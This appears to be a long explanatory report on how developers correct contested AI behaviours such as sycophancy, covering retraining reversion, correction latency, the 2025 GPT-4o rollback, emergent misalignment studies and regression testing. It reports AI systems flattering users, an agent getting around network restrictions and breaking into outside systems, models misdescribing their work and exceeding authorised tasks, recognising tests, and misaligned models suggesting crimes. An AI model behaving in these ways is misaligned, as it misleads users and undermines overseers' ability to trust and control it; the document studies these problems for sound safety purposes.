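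Researchers tested whether it is easier to train a model back toward an earlier state than forward to a later one. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and saved copies at successive points, then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. Going backwards was easier, as measured by lower training error, in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny, as with 0.1719 against 0.1721.

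In another experiment, the researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on a smaller number of bad ones. The models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but they got worse faster and ended up behaving worse than the others. The initial decline was steeper in larger models, at least between half a billion and seven billion weights, and in models with more initial training. These results suggest that a developer can't make a correction last simply by adding more examples of it.

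Use alone will not make a corrected assistant go back to flattering people, because its weights do not change unless someone retrains them. Ji and colleagues saw the reversion only when they trained the models in the opposite direction. The risk comes from further training, either by the developer or, if the weights are published, by outsiders. For example, a developer might reuse an old set of user ratings while improving the assistant's coding.

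These findings seem to contradict *Value Drifts*, in which the values from supervised fine-tuning mostly survived later training. But the later training in that study used common datasets whose paired answers took similar stances, whereas Ji and colleagues chose data that directly opposed the earlier training. Values that survive training that barely addresses them can still be easy to change with training that targets them.

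Elasticity may make a contested value easier or harder to reverse, depending on where the value came from. If a developer introduced it with a small amount of post-training, removing it moves the model back towards its initial state, which should be easier. If it comes from habits in the initial text, the developer is working against a much larger body of data and may have to repeat the correction in every later version. A model's readiness to agree could plausibly have either origin.

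The experiments are from 2024 and used models that were small even then, but researchers still build on the idea. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), reversion comes mainly from training examples whose target answers differ sharply from what the model would currently produce. A developer might want to leave such examples out to protect existing behaviour, but a reversal needs them because its purpose is to change the model's current answers.

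### Methods that target one trait

Ideally, a developer would change only a model's readiness to agree. Vennemeyer and colleagues turned the internal signals for agreement or praise up or down, which avoids retraining, but such methods aren't always reliable. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which adjusting such signals had inconsistent effects or the opposite of the intended effect.

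Other methods are designed to change only part of the model, or to correct a particular fault using the data behind it. The survey *Beyond Static Models* describes LEMoE and BaFT, which update selected components and freeze others, and LANCET, which traces an unwanted behaviour to the training data that influenced it most and uses that information to correct the model. The survey suggests putting safety rules in frozen layers and preferences about helpfulness in small add-on modules, but finds no alignment method that yet keeps the two in separate, identifiable parts. Such a method would let a developer retrain the helpfulness modules without risking the safety rules.

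*Toward Stable Value Alignment* takes the separation further by leaving the original weights unchanged. As the model writes, a small extra network uses the model's internal signals to score how acceptable the answer looks so far. The network then calculates which change would raise the score and converts that change into a few artificial tokens (units of input, like pieces of words), which the main model processes as it continues. This repeats at every step, so the network's influence can increase when an answer starts to go wrong and decrease otherwise.

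The researchers tested this design on four models, from GPT-2 with 124 million weights to a Mistral model with seven billion, and report that it generally cut harmfulness scores by more than 70% while keeping the text fluent. A developer that changed its mind could retrain or remove the extra network and still have the original model unchanged. This helps much less when the weights are published, because anyone could run the model without the extra network.

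But harmfulness is a broad category, and success there doesn't show that the method can adjust a single trait such as agreement. The extra network learned what to discourage by training on large datasets of answers labeled by whether they were harmful in context. To use it against flattery, a developer would need similar labels for flattery, and someone would have to decide whether each answer telling a user "you did nothing wrong" was kind or sycophantic.

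## How long a correction takes

While a developer labels answers as kind or sycophantic, trains on them and tests the result, people go on using the version it wants to replace. Correction latency is the time from the first appearance of a contested behaviour to its removal from the versions people use. If the work proceeds one stage at a time, the latency is a sum:

$$L = T_{\text{detection}}+T_{\text{diagnosis}}+T_{\text{decision}}+T_{\text{data}}+T_{\text{training}}+T_{\text{evaluation}}+T_{\text{rollout}}$$

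Faster computers shorten training and some of the evaluation. Most of the other stages depend on people.

### What sets the length of each stage

Detection is quick when someone is already measuring the behaviour. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI intended to work offline got around network restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. The violation was easy to detect because an offline agent shouldn't contact anything.

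Flattery has no such rule, so somebody must define sycophancy and build a classifier that applies the definition before anyone can measure a change. If the share of sycophantic answers then rose from 9% to 12%, a random sample of about 1,600 conversations from each version would be enough to detect the rise four times out of five. A popular assistant has that many conversations in very little time.

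Diagnosis means finding out what caused the behaviour. OpenAI describes its regular ChatGPT updates as combinations of many small changes, which it tests separately before merging them into one model. If a fault arises only when the changes are combined, testing them separately won't reveal it. Engineers can train further versions that leave out some of the changes, but three changes allow eight combinations and ten allow 1,024, so they have to guess which ones are worth trying.

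Deciding whether to make a correction can take anywhere from an hour to a year. For a value choice, this may well be the longest stage, because people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether an assistant is too warm. The time needed to prepare data depends on how many examples the developer needs and how much human judgement goes into each. Training time depends on the size of the model and the method used.

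Evaluation takes time partly because a developer has to check much more than the behaviour it meant to correct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an October update to two models, has separate sections on health, hallucinations, obeying restrictions, deceiving users and several ways of tricking a model into misbehaving. Computers can run many of these tests at once. Trials with real users take longer, because people have to use the model for a while before their reactions are very informative.

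Rollout, finally, takes hours or days for a chat application. It takes longer to reach businesses that have stayed on an old snapshot.

Some stages can overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that detection takes 3 days, diagnosis 7, the decision 2, data preparation 14, training 5, evaluation 10 and rollout 2, for a total of 43 days. If writers start on the data when the diagnosis starts, the diagnosis and the decision both fit within the 14 days of data preparation, and the total drops to 34. However, the writers may learn from the diagnosis that they have been writing the wrong examples. A developer can also build new tests while others prepare the data, train several candidate versions side by side, and test saved copies during training. But it can test the final weights only after training ends, and if they fail, it has to repeat some of the earlier stages, which adds to the total.

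A finished correction may also have to wait for the next regular release. OpenAI published safety reports on new versions of its Sol model on 7 October and 17 November 2026. A correction that just missed the first date would have waited almost six weeks for the second, unless OpenAI made a special release for it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update gives dates for most of these stages. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. The update combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, the assistant's memory of past conversations and more recent data. The updated model's answers flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

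Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company also had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

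These impressions conflicted with good results on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on the test results and launched the new version, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's A/B tests also use those ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, to judge whether a new version is better. If users rated agreeable answers higher, their ratings would have pushed the model towards flattery in training and then improved the flattering version's results in the test.

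After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded by Sunday 27 April that the behaviour was not what it wanted. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. That makes roughly five days from the first users' exposure to the end of the rollback, with partial relief after three or four. (One could start the clock earlier, with the users in the A/B test.)

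Detection took up most of those five days. The decision took hours and the rollout about a day, while data preparation and training took no time. Diagnosis added no delay because OpenAI could go back to the old version without knowing what was wrong with the new one. On 2 May, with the rollback complete, its explanation was still only an "early assessment" that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

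OpenAI could do all this because it had an acceptable earlier version. That version had been in general use until the week of the update, so OpenAI knew how it behaved with real users and didn't have to evaluate it like a new model. It was acceptable only in relative terms, since OpenAI promised "more balanced responses" but didn't promise to eliminate sycophancy, and its staff had already worried about sycophancy in GPT-4o. Users presumably also lost any improvements the update had made.

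Without that version, the wait could have been much longer. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a little under a year, or about one every ten weeks. It could surely have released a correction sooner than that, but it would have had to do so before understanding the fault.

OpenAI then changed its testing. The safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch too, even if the evidence is testers' impressions and even if the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional trial phase for some updates, in which volunteers would comment before release.

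It promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected few people to notice. Leaving updates unannounced slows detection, because a user who gets an oddly gushing answer cannot tell whether the model has changed or the answer is due to chance.

### When there is no version to go back to

A forward correction normally needs all seven stages. It is the only option when every earlier version shows the same behaviour, as may have been true of Claude's relationship advice. A developer can sometimes limit the harm in the meantime by withdrawing a function, as Google did in 2024 when it stopped its Gemini assistant from generating images of people. This also blocks uncontested images, and the company still has to produce a better version. Withdrawing a function wouldn't work for sycophancy, because sycophancy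 is part of the assistant's manner, which a developer can't remove while keeping the assistant running.

OpenAI faced a forward correction in September 2026, this time before release. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, in October, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the launch. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version. In some tests the model inaccurately described what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

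This involved a value choice about how far an AI agent should push on before it asks permission. An agent trained to stop at every obstacle will be safe but not very useful. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the new model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping short. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within bounds.

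OpenAI seemed to have solved this problem a few weeks earlier. *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement of 3 September, describes a test of whether a model would exceed its assigned scope when a task was hard or impossible. OpenAI built the test after its agents broke out of a security exercise in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when run without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. One test can't cover every way of exceeding instructions, but this sequence of events suggests that a developer may have to make the same correction again in the next version.

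OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it to the public, so users could keep using GPT-6 Astra and did not have to wait for a correction. They did have to wait for the improvements that the shelved version would have brought, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement.

Those 50 days are a poor estimate of how long a forward correction takes. OpenAI had found the fault before announcing it. It had also paused training of its most capable models after the September network incident and had only recently resumed by the time of the release, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new version also included unrelated improvements, such as those to spreadsheets and slides. The correction alone might have taken less time, or the company might have released it before it was complete.

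Some evidence supports the second possibility. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the release, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acts as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Because the comparison is with GPT-6, it doesn't establish how much OpenAI improved on the shelved model, but in this respect the company released a model worse than the one its users already had.

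The same report shows why evaluation is hard to rush. OpenAI found that the new models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and it had to adjust what they refuse. It also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could recognise when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. A developer may therefore have to learn from ordinary use whether its correction worked, so the detection stage would again take place in public.

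### What delay costs

The simplest way to measure the harm from a slow correction is to count the bad answers people receive. If an assistant has a million conversations a day about personal decisions, and an update makes it sycophantic in an extra 3% of them, that adds 30,000 sycophantic conversations a day, or 150,000 over five days and 1.5 million over fifty. If a new system prompt halves the excess after three days, the five-day total falls to 120,000. When a correction takes longer, a crude early measure like this can prevent more bad answers than finishing training a week sooner.

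This arithmetic assumes that people's values stay the same while they wait. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, drop that assumption in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. They simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, in a society whose norms change.

Each person's values are a point in a space of 60 dimensions. Another point, the environment, stands for the values that would currently serve that person best. At every step, the person's values shift at random. They also move a little towards the environment, as the person learns from experience, and a little towards the average of their friends' values. The assistant keeps an estimate of the person's values, based on the past, and the person's values move towards that estimate too, with strength α. The estimate catches up with the person's values at a rate λ, so an assistant with a low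 λ is slow to update.

For one person without friends or random shifts, the researchers solved the equations exactly. If the environment drifts at a steady speed, the person ends up trailing it by this many steps:

$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda\,w}$$

where w is how fast the person learns from experience. With the paper's default values (α and λ both 0.1, w 0.05), the lag is 40 steps. Without any influence from the assistant it would be 20. If the assistant updates ten times more slowly, the lag grows to 220.

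To simulate sudden change, the researchers moved the environment 0.8 units in a random direction. For someone whose values had fitted perfectly, utility (a measure of how well they get on in society) would drop from 1 to about 0.28. The researchers then counted the steps until average utility was back to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer the stronger the assistants' pull (α), and the times rose sharply where α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. After a larger shock of 1.5 units, people suffered badly but recovered fast when α was 0.1, whereas at 0.5 they stayed badly adapted until the simulation ended 120 steps later.

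People in the model also kept using their assistants, because use depends on how well the assistant's estimate matches the person, not on whether either matches the world. If both are wrong in the same way, use does not fall. Sycophancy makes this worse by hiding mismatches between the two. At a distance of 0.5 between the person and the estimate, the chance of use is 29% under the default settings and 78% if flattery hides four-fifths of the mismatch. A developer that relies on falling use to detect a problem would therefore detect it late. OpenAI's A/B test went wrong in a similar way.

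The simulation can't be used to estimate how many weeks a developer has, because its steps don't correspond to days, everyone in it has an assistant, and all the assistants have the same settings. It also models assistants that learn continuously from their own users, whereas a company that retrains a model changes it for everybody at intervals. Tomašev and colleagues came closer to that case in an extension that added a fixed set of developer-defined values, which they found drew different communities towards a common centre. The mechanism still carries over to retraining if people really do absorb values from assistants. Delay may then change the users as well as prolong the fault, and correcting the model wouldn't change them back.

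### Whether slow correction can be useful

The simulation also assumes that people always do better by following norms when they change. Tomašev and colleagues concede that this fails for harmful shifts, such as an erosion of human rights protections, and that an attachment to older values might then protect people. Their model doesn't distinguish harmful shifts from other changes.

Slow correction can help a developer resist government pressure. Suppose a government wants assistants to stop writing flyers that criticise its leaders, and gives a company a week to comply. If retraining takes three months, the company has a truthful reason to refuse the deadline, and journalists, courts and its own staff have time to object. A company that could retrain in a day would not have that reason. Slow correction also protects against a developer's own haste. A company that adjusts its assistant every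 week in response to complaints that arrive two weeks late will correct the same fault more than once, and may turn an assistant that flatters users into one that scolds them. Tomašev and colleagues mention a similar risk, that assistants which update very quickly could oscillate.

Still, the slowness of retraining is an imprecise safeguard. It protects bad values as well as good ones, and if a company gives in to pressure, undoing the change takes just as long. It also doesn't protect system prompts, which OpenAI showed it could change on a Sunday night. A government that wanted fewer flyers criticizing it could ask for a new prompt instead of retraining.

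The stages also differ in how much protection they offer. During the decision and the evaluation, people can raise doubts and someone can act on them, as OpenAI's testers tried to do in April 2025. Nobody outside the company can object to a training run they haven't heard of, however long it lasts. So a developer could speed up data preparation, training and rollout as much as it likes with little loss of protection, if it keeps the time for review and announces its intended changes.

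A rollback arguably needs less review than a new version, because people have already used the model it restores. That argument is strongest a few days after an update, when little else has changed. A demand to restore a version from two years ago deserves the same scrutiny as any other value choice, including who is asking for it.

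## What else changes when a model is retrained

Training an assistant to agree less readily may also make it worse at translating letters, refusing dangerous requests or answering gently when a user is in distress.

### How a change spreads

A model uses the same weights for everything it does, so training it to ask more often how a user's partner sees a quarrel also changes weights that help it answer questions about tax and cooking. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that training on quite different narrow tasks changes a model's weights in overlapping ways. A developer therefore can't assume that retraining will leave unrelated tasks unaffected.

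The simplest change is forgetting, which Li and colleagues measured. A model can lose abilities that the new examples don't use, because nothing in ordinary training protects them.

Retraining a model to change one trait can also change others. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025) states its main finding in its title. The training examples were answers rewritten to be warmer, under instructions to keep every factual detail the same, so they didn't directly teach the models any errors. One possible explanation is that warmth and agreement often occur together in human writing, so a model that learns one also learns some of the other. This finding doesn't show whether training a model to be frank would make it colder.

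Retraining a model to change one value doesn't always change its other values much. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes a lightweight method for lowering one value at a time. After the method was applied to self-direction, roughly the value of thinking and acting for oneself, a Qwen model with eight billion weights rated that value 2.96 points lower, while its ratings of other values moved by 0.28 points on average. That is fairly precise, but the model was rating written descriptions of values, and one of the other ratings could have changed by more than the average.

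### Broad lessons from narrow data

Retraining a model to do one narrow thing badly can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not. Models trained on the same flawed code also did not, on the original tests, if the requests in the training data explicitly asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching.

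Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them on 44 prompts. An automatic grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

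Models trained on wrong answers in any of the fields tested became broadly misaligned, while models trained on correct answers in the same fields did not. One model was retrained only on bad advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and reviewers are less likely to notice subtle errors.

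The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its initial training text. In their account, training on bad advice about brakes strengthens a character who would be likely to give it, and that character also behaves badly elsewhere. To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and looked for features that had become more active after the bad training. One responded mostly to speech by morally dubious characters. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

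That is good evidence that the feature matters, though it doesn't rule out other causes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says it is still unclear why narrow data generalise so broadly, because the evidence for each competing explanation comes from different data, models and training set-ups. It also argues against reporting a single misalignment rate, because two models with the same rate could need different corrections. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to give users harmful recommendations.

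Some of the internal changes involve behaviour that users value in an assistant. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of about 17% to 35% across several models and fields. In the affected models, features linked to manipulation and mocking sarcasm became stronger, while those linked to refusal, crisis response and empathetic language became weaker.

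These experiments show that a model can learn something from its training examples that nobody deliberately put there. If the frank answers in the training data happen to be contemptuous, the model may learn contempt. The experiments don't show that making an assistant franker would turn it malicious, and a company that reverses a value choice will not normally train on insecure code or dangerous medical advice. But according to a 2025 report by Woodruff, training on unusual aesthetic preferences can also cause emergent misalignment, so the training data may not have to be harmful.

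### How well repair works

Wang and colleagues found that a little retraining could repair a misaligned model. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its test answers were misaligned. Training it instead on a similarly small number of examples of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, although the original fault had nothing to do with health.

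The model repaired with health advice, however, still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice had mostly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, but it hadn't undone what the model was originally trained to do. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their earlier level by the end of the repair training.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) tested whether training on good examples could repair misalignment in three open models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. It paired each of 12 sources of misalignment with each of 12 sets of good examples. Most of the 144 combinations left little misalignment, whether or not the good examples resembled the bad ones.

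Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 safe examples, and in one set-up the model stayed aligned even when they tried to corrupt it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid repair largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. The study used only one model and eight test questions, so it doesn't overturn the other results. It does suggest that developers should check whether their corrective examples differ in length from the harmful ones before concluding that the content repaired the model.

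Retraining can also seem to repair a model more fully than it does. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. On the standard questions, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When the same questions were asked in a format that resembled the original coding data, 0.41% were misaligned, mostly on two of the eight questions. GPT-4o that had not been trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers.

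The 0.41% rate is low, and the extra training had clearly helped. The gap was much larger when the researchers mixed the good and bad examples in one round of training. When insecure code made up one-fifth of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the ordinary questions but to 22.3% of those in the coding format. Post-training normally uses mixed data. If sycophancy behaves the same way, which nobody has shown, a corrected assistant could pass every ordinary test and still flatter users whose messages resemble the data it learned to flatter from.

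Removing the harmful examples and training again may not reliably remove an unwanted behaviour. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) cites a study of seven unwanted behaviours in the OLMo 3 model, in which researchers removed the training documents that seemed most responsible for each. For six of the seven, this worked no better than removing documents at random. The methods for tracing a behaviour to its source may have picked the wrong documents.

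Adjusting a model's internal signals can partly reverse misalignment without further training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the misalignment rate of a 70-billion-weight Llama model from zero to 40.7%. Two methods of steering the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%.

### Counting what got worse

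Emergent misalignment is easy to see once someone tests for it. Ordinary updates cause smaller losses that an average score can hide. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse.

Suppose that a developer tests two versions on the same 1,000 cases. The old version passes 900 and the new one 930, which looks like a clear improvement. But 40 of the cases that the old version passed now fail:

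| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version failed | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The gain of 30 is the difference between 70 positive flips and 40 negative ones. The two totals alone are not enough to work out these counts, because they are consistent with any number of negative flips from 0 to 70.

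How bad the 40 flips look depends on the denominator. They are 4% of all cases, which is the share of the whole test that got worse. They are 4.4% of the cases the old version passed, which is the risk that a correct answer a user relied on is now wrong. They are also 57% of the new version's 70 errors, and because these errors are new, they are likely to surprise people who had learned to work around the old ones.

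Papers use the name "negative flip rate" for more than one of these. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, divide by all cases, following the 2021 work on image classifiers that introduced the measure. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by only the cases that the old version got right, so their percentages are at least as high for the same result. On one test of general knowledge and reasoning, they count 365 flips among the 1,245 questions that the old version got right, a rate of 29.3%. Dividing by all 3,000 questions would give 12.2%.

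### Training a new version to keep old successes

The models in *MUSCLE* (2024) are now old, but its method is still a clear example of how to train for fewer flips. Echterhoff and colleagues studied updates within the Llama, Vicuna and Phi families, such as Llama 1 to Llama 2. They fine-tuned each version for the same tasks, including choosing the sensible continuation of a description, everyday physical reasoning, school mathematics and summarising conversations.

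On the first of these tasks, accuracy barely changed between Llama 1 and Llama 2, rising from 72.74% to 72.91%. Yet 10.27% of all cases were negative flips, which Llama 1 got right and Llama 2 got wrong, and a slightly larger share flipped the other way. In total, about one answer in five switched between right and wrong.

To reduce the flips, the researchers gave the new version some additional training on the same task. The quantity they minimised, in simplified notation, was:

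$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i D_i^{\text{old}}+(1-m_i)D_i^{\text{new}}\right]$$

The sum runs over the n tokens of a training example. D measures how far the predictions of the model in training are from those of the old version or the ordinary new version. The switch m is 1 where the model in training predicts the wrong token, so that it imitates the old version there, and 0 where it predicts the right token, so that it imitates the new one.

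For Llama on the continuation task, the method cut flips from 10.27% to 6.10% of cases, a reduction of about 40%. Accuracy also rose to 79.53%, which left fewer errors that could be flips. But flips fell from about 38% to 30% of errors, so the higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the drop.

The method worked much less well for updates that had greatly improved the model. When Phi 1.5 became Phi 2, flips on the same task rose slightly, from 3.09% to 3.33%. When Phi 1 became Phi 1.5, the method lowered the new model's accuracy on school mathematics by three points, probably because Phi 1 had solved only 3.4% of the problems and had little worth imitating.

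### Predicting which answers will get worse

If a developer could tell which answers an update was likely to spoil, it could send those requests to a person or to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested whether any signal from the models could identify those answers. They used five updates between open models of seven to nine billion weights, such as Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 and Mistral v0.2 to v0.3. They treated a sixth update, Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a special case because the new version was so much stronger. They tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, two of mathematics problems and two of programming problems.

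Across the five main updates, the new version failed between 2.6% and 55.2% of the test items that the old one had passed. The highest rate was for Mistral on competition mathematics, where the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved, although its overall accuracy was 1.8 points higher.

Some signals came from a single version, mainly its confidence in its answer. Others compared the versions, for instance by measuring how much more probable the new answer was under the new version than under the old. The new version's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. Combining several comparisons rarely improved on the best single comparison.

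Even the good results depend on knowing which questions the old version got right, and in ordinary use a developer usually lacks that information. On the larger multiple-choice test, confidence ranked a flipped answer above an unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time when the researchers looked only at those questions. When they included all questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Low confidence presumably also picks out questions that were too hard for both versions.

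Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. In one programming test with Gemma models, this raised accuracy by 1.8 points and prevented 29.4% of the flips, but that was only five of 17. In two other trials, it prevented more than a quarter of the flips but produced no net gain, because the old version missed some questions that the new one would have answered correctly. The researchers also chose the signals after seeing the results. Their method needs access to the models' internal probabilities, so customers of a hosted model generally couldn't use it themselves.

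### Tests, old answers and gradual release

Developers can't yet predict regressions reliably, so they have to test for them. A regression suite is a fixed collection of cases, each with a set standard for passing, that a developer runs on every new version. After training, the developer runs the old and new versions on the suite, lists the negative flips (cases the old version passed and the new one fails) and decides whether they are serious enough to delay the release. The average score isn't enough, since 40 new failures on questions about medicines would matter more than 70 new successes on trivia.

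A chat assistant can also give different answers to the same question, so the developer has to allow for chance. Suppose each version gives an acceptable answer 90% of the time. If the developer samples one answer from each, the old version will pass and the new one fail in 9% of cases (0.9 × 0.1), even if the versions are identical. A suite of 1,000 such cases would show about 90 negative flips due to chance alone. Sheng and Lu avoided this by making their models always choose the most probable token, but developers who want to test an assistant as people actually use it should sample each question many times and compare the rates.

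Developers can prevent some regressions before testing by training the new model towards the old version's good answers, as in *MUSCLE*. A simpler way is to add good answers from the old version to the new training data, but as with any stored examples, this risks bringing back answers that the developer now regrets.

In a staged rollout, a developer gives the new version to a small share of users and expands the share only if nothing goes wrong. If an assistant has a million conversations a day and 1% go to the new version, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations will appear about ten times on the first day. Everybody else still has the old version, and the developer can send the test group back to it. But this only works if somebody recognises that those ten conversations went wrong. OpenAI's small-scale trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update missed the problem because the users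 in it seemed to like the new version.

### Regression without an answer key

These studies all depend on knowing which answer is right. Competition mathematics problems have solutions, and programmers can run code to see whether it works. There is no comparable way to check an answer about the quarrel with the partner. *Model vs. User* (2026) describes value alignment as having no unique ground truth, and notes that either of two opposed values may suit a particular user and situation.

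Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 100 accounts of quarrels. The old version sides with the user in 60 and the new one in 30. The new version has stopped siding with the user in 35 cases and started to in 5. People who come to an assistant for comfort would count 35 negative flips and 5 positive ones, while people who want frankness would count the reverse, even if both groups agree on what the assistant answered in every case.

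The same happens with refusals. If a new version writes the flyer about the Thai king that the old one declined to write, the user gets an answer, but the Thai government may have preferred the refusal. Refining the negative flip rate can't settle which of them is right, because someone has to decide which answers are correct before the rate can be calculated.

A developer therefore has to decide which old behaviours are worth keeping before it counts regressions or penalises departures from those behaviours in training. The switch m in the *MUSCLE* formula works only if there is a correct token to compare with. If the developer treats the old version's answers as correct, the method trains the new model to preserve the value that the developer wants to reverse. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that their method may transfer the old version's biases to the new one, but they did not study this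 risk.

They also propose counting cases where both versions are wrong but in different ways, because users may have learned to cope with the old mistakes. That makes sense for a summarising tool. But with an assistant that flatters people, users' familiarity with the flattery would count in favour of keeping it.

If a regression suite was written when the developer preferred a warmer assistant, it will count warm answers as passes, and a successful correction will look like a series of failures. The developer has to change those labels, but if it does so after seeing the results, it can excuse almost any side effect as intended. It would be better to sort the cases before training starts. Some answers, such as correct translations and careful responses to users in crisis, should stay the same under any view of the dispute, while others are meant to change. For cases on which people disagree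 and the developer has made no decision, it can report how often the answers changed and in which direction, without calling the change an improvement or a regression.

Sorting the cases this way makes the judgement visible, but someone still has to make it. Employees know the model best but may share their employer's interest in pleasing customers. Users know what they like, but the choice also affects other people, such as the partner in the quarrel, who never sees the conversation. If the developer asks several groups to label the same cases, it can at least publish a separate flip rate for each. A single average would hide the disagreement between groups and depend mainly on how many people from each took part.

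Personalisation would avoid some of these conflicts. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a psychological theory of 19 values, none of them inherently good or bad, and notes that one answer can't fully satisfy them all. Its system estimates a user's values from a questionnaire and adapts the answer to them. A user who prefers comfort could then keep it while another gets frankness, and the developer could count regressions against each user's own preferences. This works fairly well for questions of tone, but less well for the quarrel, since the partner didn't fill in the questionnaire. It also can't settle what the assistant should refuse to do for anyone.

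## Old versions: pinning, retirement and preserved weights

A business that fears regressions can stay on an old snapshot of a hosted model, with its old values, for as long as the developer keeps running it, which may be a year or two.

### From release to retirement

Each model version that a developer releases through its API has a name, which customers' software includes in every request. Some names always refer to the same snapshot, and a customer that uses one is pinned to that snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says the company never changes the weights behind an existing model ID and releases any updated version under a new one. Some older Claude models also have an alias, a shorter name that points to the newest snapshot. *The next generation of Claude Models* says Anthropic typically moved the alias to a new snapshot within a week of its release. A customer using the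 alias would then receive a correction without doing anything. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, the short name has referred to a fixed version, so a correction reaches customers only when they change the name in their software.

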